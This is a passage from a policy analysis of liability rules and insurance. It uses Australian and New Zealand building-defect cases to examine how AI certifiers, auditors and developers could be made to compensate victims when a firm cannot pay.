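Australian states already use proportionate liability for most claims of carelessness, and the fire at Melbourne's Lacrosse tower shows how a tribunal assigns the percentages. The builder, LU Simon, had relied on professional advisers when it installed the combustible panels. In 2019 the tribunal divided responsibility as follows:

| Party | What went wrong | Share | Approximate amount |
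|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engineer | Did not properly assess the panels or warn about them | 39% | A$2.2 million |
| Certifier (the building surveyor) | Approved panels that did not meet the code | 33% | A$1.9 million |
| Architect | Did not correct the specification or check the sample panel properly | 25% | A$1.4 million |
| Resident's guest | Left a cigarette in a plastic container on a balcony | 3% | A$0.2 million |

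The certifier's one-third share is well above the 20% or so that New Zealand courts usually assign to a council. Much of the difference arises because the tribunal found that the builder, LU Simon, had taken reasonable care, so no blame went to the party that normally bears the most. The certifier was also responsible for checking the point on which the panels failed. Victoria's Court of Appeal largely upheld the decision in 2021.

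LU Simon had to pay the flat-owners everything and then recover 97% from its advisers, so the owners did not have to collect from four different parties. Their main claim was that LU Simon had broken the warranties that Victorian law writes into home-building contracts, which a builder can do without being careless. The tribunal held that proportionate liability did not apply to such a claim. LU Simon was left with the guest's 3% because nobody obtained an order against him.

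The rule divided the loss among the professionals, but the owners were protected because the builder was solvent. If LU Simon had gone out of business, the owners would have had to persuade the tribunal that each adviser owed them a duty of care, and then collect each adviser's share separately. If the fire engineer had also been insolvent, the owners would have lost 42% of their damages, or about A$2.4 million.

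### Pafburn and the duty nobody can pass on

New South Wales gave owners a different route in 2020, when it passed a law letting them claim economic loss from people who carry out construction work. Those people owe the owners a duty that they cannot delegate. The owners of a Sydney apartment building sued its developer, Madarina, and its head contractor, Pafburn, which had agreed to construct the whole building. Both companies argued that subcontractors and others had caused the defects, and that under proportionate liability each company should pay only for its own share of the loss.

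In December 2024 Australia's High Court rejected that argument by four judges to three. The 2020 law is subject to the state's general civil liability statute, which contains the proportionate liability scheme. But that scheme has an exception for *vicarious liability*, meaning liability for somebody else's wrongdoing, and the statute treats the breach of a duty that cannot be delegated as if it were vicarious liability. The majority concluded that a developer or head contractor responsible for the whole building is liable for all the careless work on it. Either can still try to recover money from a subcontractor, but bears the risk that the subcontractor cannot pay.

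Under *Pafburn*, the companies that ran the project and chose the subcontractors bear the missing share. That seems better than leaving it with the council or the owner, since those companies could have checked whether a subcontractor was sound and insured. In the worked example, a solvent builder would owe the owner the full $1,000,000 instead of $600,000. But the builder in the example is bankrupt, so the owner would still bear $800,000 unless there was also a developer who could pay. A company set up for one project and then wound up can escape the ruling altogether.

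### New Zealand's Building Amendment Bill

New Zealand's Building Amendment Bill was introduced on 29 June 2026, according to *Building Amendment Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts. When several parties contribute to defective building work, the bill would make each liable only for its own share, reversing the position that the government took after both Law Commission reviews. According to the explanatory note to New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill*, the focus is "the liability of the defendant and not the recovery of the plaintiff".

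The bill relies on two kinds of cover to protect homeowners. Residential work that is worth $100,000 or more, requires a consent and includes *restricted building work* (the critical work on a home that the law reserves for licensed practitioners) would need a home warranty. The warranty would have to last at least one year for defective work and ten years for structural defects. Architects, engineers and other design professionals would have to carry professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims for careless work. Failing to meet either requirement would be an offence.

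In the worked example, the designer's insurance could pay $200,000 and the warranty could pay the builder's $600,000 if it covered the defect, so the owner would pay nothing. The Putmans found their wet insulation about three years after the certifier had passed the house. By then, a warranty would have helped them only if a leaking wall counted as a structural defect.

Some owners would get less protection. Proportionate liability would apply to claims by hotel investors like those at Spencer on Byron, but they would have no compulsory warranty. Restricted building work covers houses and apartment blocks up to about ten metres high, so the warranty requirement also appears to leave out people who buy flats in taller buildings. The bill would ban contractual limits on liability for defects, but only for smaller residential buildings. Builders and designers could still negotiate limits on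 taller or commercial ones. The explanatory note justifies this by describing the parties as sophisticated, which may be true of the developer who signs the contract but is hardly true of someone who later buys a flat in the building.

The bill would also let ministers suspend the warranty and insurance requirements for up to two years at a time, with extensions, if cover became scarce or too expensive. The power is justified because New Zealand's certifiers had to close when their insurers withdrew in 2002 and the law made no exception. But the explanatory note describes no matching power to suspend proportionate liability. In a similar crisis, owners could lose the warranty and still be unable to make a solvent party pay the missing share. A simple amendment could restore joint and several liability for any house started during a suspension.

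Nobody yet knows how many firms will offer the warranties. An MBIE manager quoted in interest.co.nz's *Mandatory home warranties* said there were positive signs of more competition, including interest from Australia.

The bill would also let councils transfer all their inspection work to another consent authority, including a private one, and would require them to take it back if the new authority could not do it. In the example, if a private authority closed after a careless inspection, its 20% share would be uncollectable too, and the owner would depend entirely on the warranty and the designer's insurance.

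The bill passed its first reading on 2 July and went to a parliamentary committee (MBIE, *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system*), with submissions due by 15 November (Carters, *The Building Amendment Bill needs you!*, 2026). But Parliament dissolved on 1 October for the election (Reuters, *New Zealand Parliament dissolved ahead of tight November vote*, 2026), and unfinished bills lapse at dissolution unless the next Parliament reinstates them (New Zealand Parliament, *Constitution Amendment Act 2005*).

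Whether it will do so is uncertain. The coalition that introduced the bill fell short of a majority and needs the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a new government was unlikely before the new year.

Even if the new Parliament revives and passes the bill, proportionate liability would apply only to work that gets consent at least a year after the bill becomes law. If it became law in mid-2027, councils would remain jointly liable for careless inspections of work approved before mid-2028. Owners have up to ten years after a careless act to sue, so some claims could arrive in the late 2030s.

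## Making sure there is money to pay

Under New Zealand's bill, homeowners would rely on warranties and insurance when a builder could not pay its share. People harmed by a certified AI system will need similar sources of money, because a bankrupt auditor cannot pay the damages a court orders. An auditor's ability to pay also affects how carefully it works.

### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is *judgment proof* if it cannot pay all the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care. They also take on risky work that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. A person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm acts as if the harm were only $30,000, because that is the most they can lose. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets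 builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

In Shavell's model, *x* is what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* is the resulting chance of an accident, *h* is the harm and *y* is the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. If its assets are smaller than the harm, a firm that must pay for any accident it causes minimises *x + p(x)y*. The further *y* falls below *h*, the less the firm gains from being careful.

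Certifiers are usually liable only if they were careless, which gives them a stronger incentive to take care than if they had to pay for every accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certifier's mistake could cause $2 billion of harm, and that a $500,000 test would cut the chance of that from 0.5% to 0.4%, preventing $2 million of harm on average. If the certifier had to pay for every accident, it would gain from running the test only if it had more than $500 million to lose. If it is liable only when it skips the test, running the test removes its liability entirely, so having more than $100 million to lose is enough. A small auditor has far less than that, so it would still skip the test.

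Such a firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily either. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. For an auditor with $2 million that bought $200 million of cover, the share would be 99%.

### Why claims arrive together

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 certificates, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the certifiers' mistakes are unrelated, an insurer with $20 million in hand would run short less than once in 500 years. But if every certificate relies on the same mistaken test, the insurer might pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Its average cost is the same, but the insurer now needs $1 billion in hand. If investors want an extra 10% a year for putting their money at risk, the annual premium per certificate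 rises from about $11,000 to $100,000.

That assumes the insurer knows the chance is 1%. With a new technology it has to guess, and after the first few claims it may suspect that all the other certificates are wrong too. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the professional did the work. The insurer can therefore add an exclusion at the next renewal and stop covering mistakes the certifier made years earlier. Victims who discover the fault a year later than others may then find that the policy no longer covers their claims.

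New Zealand's insurers began withdrawing in this way in 2002. By April 2004, most had cancelled council inspectors' and private certifiers' cover for leaks or added exclusions, according to Good Returns' *Leaky Home Insurance Scare* (2004).

Claims over AI could be linked even more closely, because one faulty model can harm customers in many countries in the same week. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that companies in different industries build on the same models, so one failure can spread across all of them. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that large insurers cite too little data and "unprecedented correlation" as problems. Auditors who use the same tests can add to the problem by missing the same fault, and a shared standard would have the same drawback.

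### A $2 billion loss

In a hypothetical case, an AI system causes $2 billion of harm. A court finds the developer 75% at fault, the deployer (the company that used the system in its own service) 15%, and the certifier 10%. Their shares are $1.5 billion, $300 million and $200 million. The certifier has $20 million of insurance and almost nothing else, so it cannot pay about $180 million of its share.

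Under joint and several liability, the developer and the deployer cover the missing $180 million. If they split it according to blame, the developer pays an extra $150 million and the deployer an extra $30 million. Under proportionate liability, the victims don't receive the $180 million. The table shows what happens if the developer has less money, assuming the deployer can pay at most $400 million.

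| What the developer can pay | Victims' loss, joint and several liability | Victims' loss, proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| Its full share and more | $0 | $180 million |
| At most $1 billion | $580 million | $680 million |
| Nothing | $1.58 billion | $1.68 billion |

The choice of rule makes a difference of at most $180 million, compared with more than $1.5 billion for the developer's ability to pay. A legislature that worries only about uninsured auditors would neglect the larger risk that the developer can't pay.

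In the building cases, the builder or developer had often vanished, and a council that was 20% at fault could end up paying for the whole loss. Here the AI developer is both the party most at fault and the one most likely to have money, and joint liability raises its bill by only a tenth, from $1.5 billion to $1.65 billion. The councils' complaint that a minor party pays for everyone is therefore much weaker when an AI developer makes it.

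The objection to joint liability would carry more weight if a large accountancy firm did the auditing. If the developer could pay nothing, the firm could owe hundreds of millions of dollars beyond its 10% share, and that risk might keep wealthy firms out of the market. A legislature could make the developer and the deployer jointly liable and limit the certifier's liability to its own share. Victims would lose nothing from that limit as long as the developer could pay.

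There is a limit to what even a large developer can pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the prospectus for the company's share sale warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too big for insurers to cover. Anthropic had also reached a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports the company's warning that no single insurer may have the capacity for such an incident.

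A developer may also have promised to pay other parties' losses. Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, and Tomei and colleagues note that AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited ones to keep up sales. If the deployer in the example held an indemnity that covered this harm, it could pass its $330 million back to the developer, which would then owe $1.98 billion. The disaster would probably drive away the developer's customers and investors, so its earlier wealth is a poor guide to what victims could collect.

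### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

American businesses usually have a general liability policy, which pays for injuries and property damage they cause. Professionals also buy *errors and omissions* insurance, which pays for losses caused by their careless work. An AI auditor would rely mainly on this insurance.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of these requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and exclusions began to take effect in January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording and is unrelated to the standards organisation ISO, also published optional AI exclusions for insurers. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's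 policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. No *admitted* product (one sold by a state-licensed insurer) replaced the lost cover.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through errors and omissions policies too. This matters more to auditors, because a policy that excludes claims arising from AI could be almost useless to a firm that audits only AI.

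Other policies do not mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said broad exclusions could also create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An injured person might not learn whether an auditor's policy covered the claim until the insurer and the auditor had fought about it in court.

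Specialist insurers did start selling AI cover, usually with narrow definitions and conditions on how customers manage their systems. According to *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), policies that expressly cover AI liability appeared during 2025 and 2026, with eight-figure limits per organisation. Even $99 million, the top of that range, would pay for less than half of the certifier's share in the example and about 5% of the whole loss.

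*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to build up the insurance market. On Shavell's analysis, insurance exclusions make companies with a lot to lose more careful, because their own money is at risk. But a small auditor without cover has little to lose, and its victims have nobody to collect from.

Governments can at least end the uncertainty by ruling quickly on insurers' pending requests for exclusions, whichever way they decide. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend that governments require explicit cover for AI risks from any frontier developer that sells to them.

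### Compulsory insurance and Article 31

A law can require certifiers to carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they would pay $1,000 on average. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of harm they cause on average. Some people will then decide the activity is not worth the risk.

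Whether they take more care depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions. If it can, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. If it can't, they pay the same premium however careless they are, and have less of their own money at stake than they would without insurance. In that case, compulsory insurance can make accidents more likely, even though it pays the victims.

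Bauer reaches a related result about what insurance tells clients. Bauer's model concerns professionals who use AI and promise to pay if they miss its errors. Competent professionals expect to pay less often, so the promise can help clients recognise them. The range of jobs over which this works grows with

*W* + (1 + *λ*)*qK*

where *W* is the professional's own capital, *K* is the insurer's money, *λ* is the insurer's mark-up and *q* is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals how competent the professional is. With $2 million of capital, $20 million of cover, a 20% mark-up and *q* at one half, the total is $14 million. If the insurer never checks, it is $2 million, however much cover the professional buys. The model has only two types of professional and one kind of certificate, so these sums are no guide to real prices. But the lesson probably applies to AI auditors too. A certificate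 is not more trustworthy just because an insurer stands behind it, unless that insurer checks the auditor's work.

Cyber insurers already do some checking of their customers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI site, describes long security questionnaires and lower premiums for customers with good safeguards, and recommends the same approach for AI. A questionnaire shows whether an auditor has a policy on testing, but an insurer would need a back-check to find out whether the auditor ran the tests.

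Article 31 of the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to have "appropriate" liability insurance but sets no minimum sum. It exempts them where the member state assumes the liability under its national law or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. Insurance for victims of the PIP implants came to about €460 each, which shows how little a policy can provide when thousands of people claim at once. The authorities that designate notified bodies should therefore decide what "appropriate" means before those bodies start work.

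The exception for states could prevent closures like those in New Zealand. If insurers stopped covering notified bodies, a member state could take on the liability and keep them open. Taxpayers would then bear a risk that insurers had refused, and the state would have a strong financial reason to supervise the notified bodies closely.

California offers no such guarantee. SB 813 disclaims any state endorsement of AI systems, and the state's immunity would make it hard to sue the state over a bad designation. Someone harmed by a system that an insolvent IVO had approved would have to seek compensation from the developer. The agency could still ask applicants to prove they have insurance or other means to pay. It would be wise to accept alternatives to insurance, as New Zealand now does, because otherwise insurers could again decide who may certify.

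### Minimum capital and liability caps

A *minimum capital* rule bars firms with too little money of their own. Unlike insurance, it does not weaken a certifier's incentive to be careful, because the certifier's own money stays at risk. But it also shuts out capable firms. Shavell (1986) imagines a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of harm but causes only $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who could easily afford the $100,000. In Shavell's later model, the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. Requiring AI auditors to hold $200 million, enough to cover the certifier's share in the example, would exclude nearly every specialist firm and leave the work to a few large ones.

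A liability cap can make a certifier easier to insure, but it adds no money for victims. In the example, a $20 million cap would leave victims with the same amount they would get from a certifier that could pay no more than $20 million. But the certifier would stay open, so someone could still correct its other certificates and answer questions about them. A cap on each claim would lose that benefit, because a hundred linked claims could still bankrupt the firm. To keep certifiers open, a cap has to limit total liability for a year or for a single fault.

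Lawmakers can also extend liability to parties that have a relationship with the person who caused the harm, such as a parent company, which is one of Shavell's remedies. If an AI developer had to pay whatever its certifier could not, the developer would pay the missing $180 million even under proportionate liability. It would then have a reason to choose a certifier with good insurance. This would not help the victims if the developer were insolvent too.

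### Warranty and compensation funds

Insurance for certifiers pays only after someone proves the certifier was careless. A warranty or compensation fund can pay the victim first and pursue the wrongdoers afterwards. Shavell (2005) cites a study in which victims received only 42% of what defendants in the American system paid, with lawyers taking much of the rest. A fund that avoided most legal disputes could pass on more to victims.

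New Zealand's leaky homes show how badly payment can match responsibility without one. Denne and Beer (2018), in *Guarantees and Insurance Products*, a report for the government, reproduce PwC's estimates:

| Party | Estimated responsibility | Expected share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | 60% | 4% |
| Councils | 20–30% | 25% |
| Designers and architects | 10–20% | None |
| Central government | None | 2% |
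| Owners | None | 69% |

Owners bore so much partly because many discovered the damage after the ten-year limit or never recognised it. Some had also been the developer, so the "none" in the table is too generous to them.

By 2018 about 53% of new homes had some form of guarantee. Denne and Beer thought a good scheme would pay the owner before working out who was to blame, charge risky builders more and refuse the worst ones. They did not find a clear case for making guarantees compulsory, since guarantees mostly spread costs that somebody has to bear anyway. Only one provider could have served the whole market, so they suggested the state might have to offer cover. In *Who's Liable Now?* (2025), the lawyers Wells and Berry-Kilgour doubt that insurers will want to cover every building defect, because builders' policies often exclude bad workmanship and leaks.

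An AI fund could pay Ana's $200,000 hospital costs and lost wages, then claim the money from the developer. A levy on developers could finance the fund, with higher rates for those with poor audits or past incidents, to reward care. But a levy of $200 million a year would take ten years to build up $2 billion, so the fund would have to borrow if the disaster came in the second year. Legislators tend to set up such funds late. *Government fund may replace leaky building insurance* (Good Returns, 2003) reports that it was only in February 2003, after several firms had closed, that New Zealand's government was considering an insurance fund for the building industry, possibly with a levy on builders, architects and certifiers.

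### Losses beyond any firm's means

Private insurers pass part of their risk to *reinsurers*, which insure insurers. For a loss that could exceed what insurers and reinsurers can pay together, the main proposals are to use money from investors, the AI industry or the state.

Tomei and colleagues suggest *catastrophe bonds*. Investors lend money for a high return, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. The money is there from the start, so nobody has to pursue a bankrupt company for it. The trigger, the event that makes the bond pay out, is hard to define. A bond that pays when a cloud service is down for 12 hours pays nothing after an 11-hour failure, even if the losses are just as large. Defining a trigger for a harmful AI system is harder still, since people may argue for years about whether the AI caused the harm.

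*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier AI companies. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and fund shared safety research. Members would have good reason to check one another because they would pay for one another's accidents, and they understand the technology better than any outside insurer. Dattani works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in such arrangements. A mutual of five companies that each pledged $400 million could pay for one $2 billion disaster, but a flaw shared by several members' models could exhaust the fund at once. Members might also agree on standards that suited them all, which would be a form of certifier capture.

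The state can take on the largest losses. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress created a programme in which the government shares insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks. Each year insurers must estimate what they would owe after hypothetical attacks, such as a particular kind of car bomb in a particular place. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes adapting this exercise to AI. An insurer might have to estimate its losses if one widely used model gave dangerous medical advice for a week. Regulators could then combine the estimates to see how much of the market depended on the same model or auditor before any claims arrived.

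FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the US Treasury in May that the terrorism programme does not suit cyber risk and that private reinsurers cannot fill the gap. It wants a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. AI would raise similar problems, since one fault can hit many policyholders at once. But a public guarantee, like any insurance, weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. A developer that expects taxpayers to pay for the worst ones has less reason to avoid them, so the state would need to charge for the guarantee and require strict audits.

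These sources could be combined. In the example, suppose proportionate liability applies and the developer can pay only $1 billion. The deployer pays its $300 million and the certifier's insurer pays $20 million, which leaves $680 million unpaid. If a mutual paid $400 million of that, the state would have to cover the remaining $280 million. It could recover that from a levy on AI developers, much as Victoria raised half of its cladding fund from building permits. Most of the companies paying the levy would not have caused the harm.
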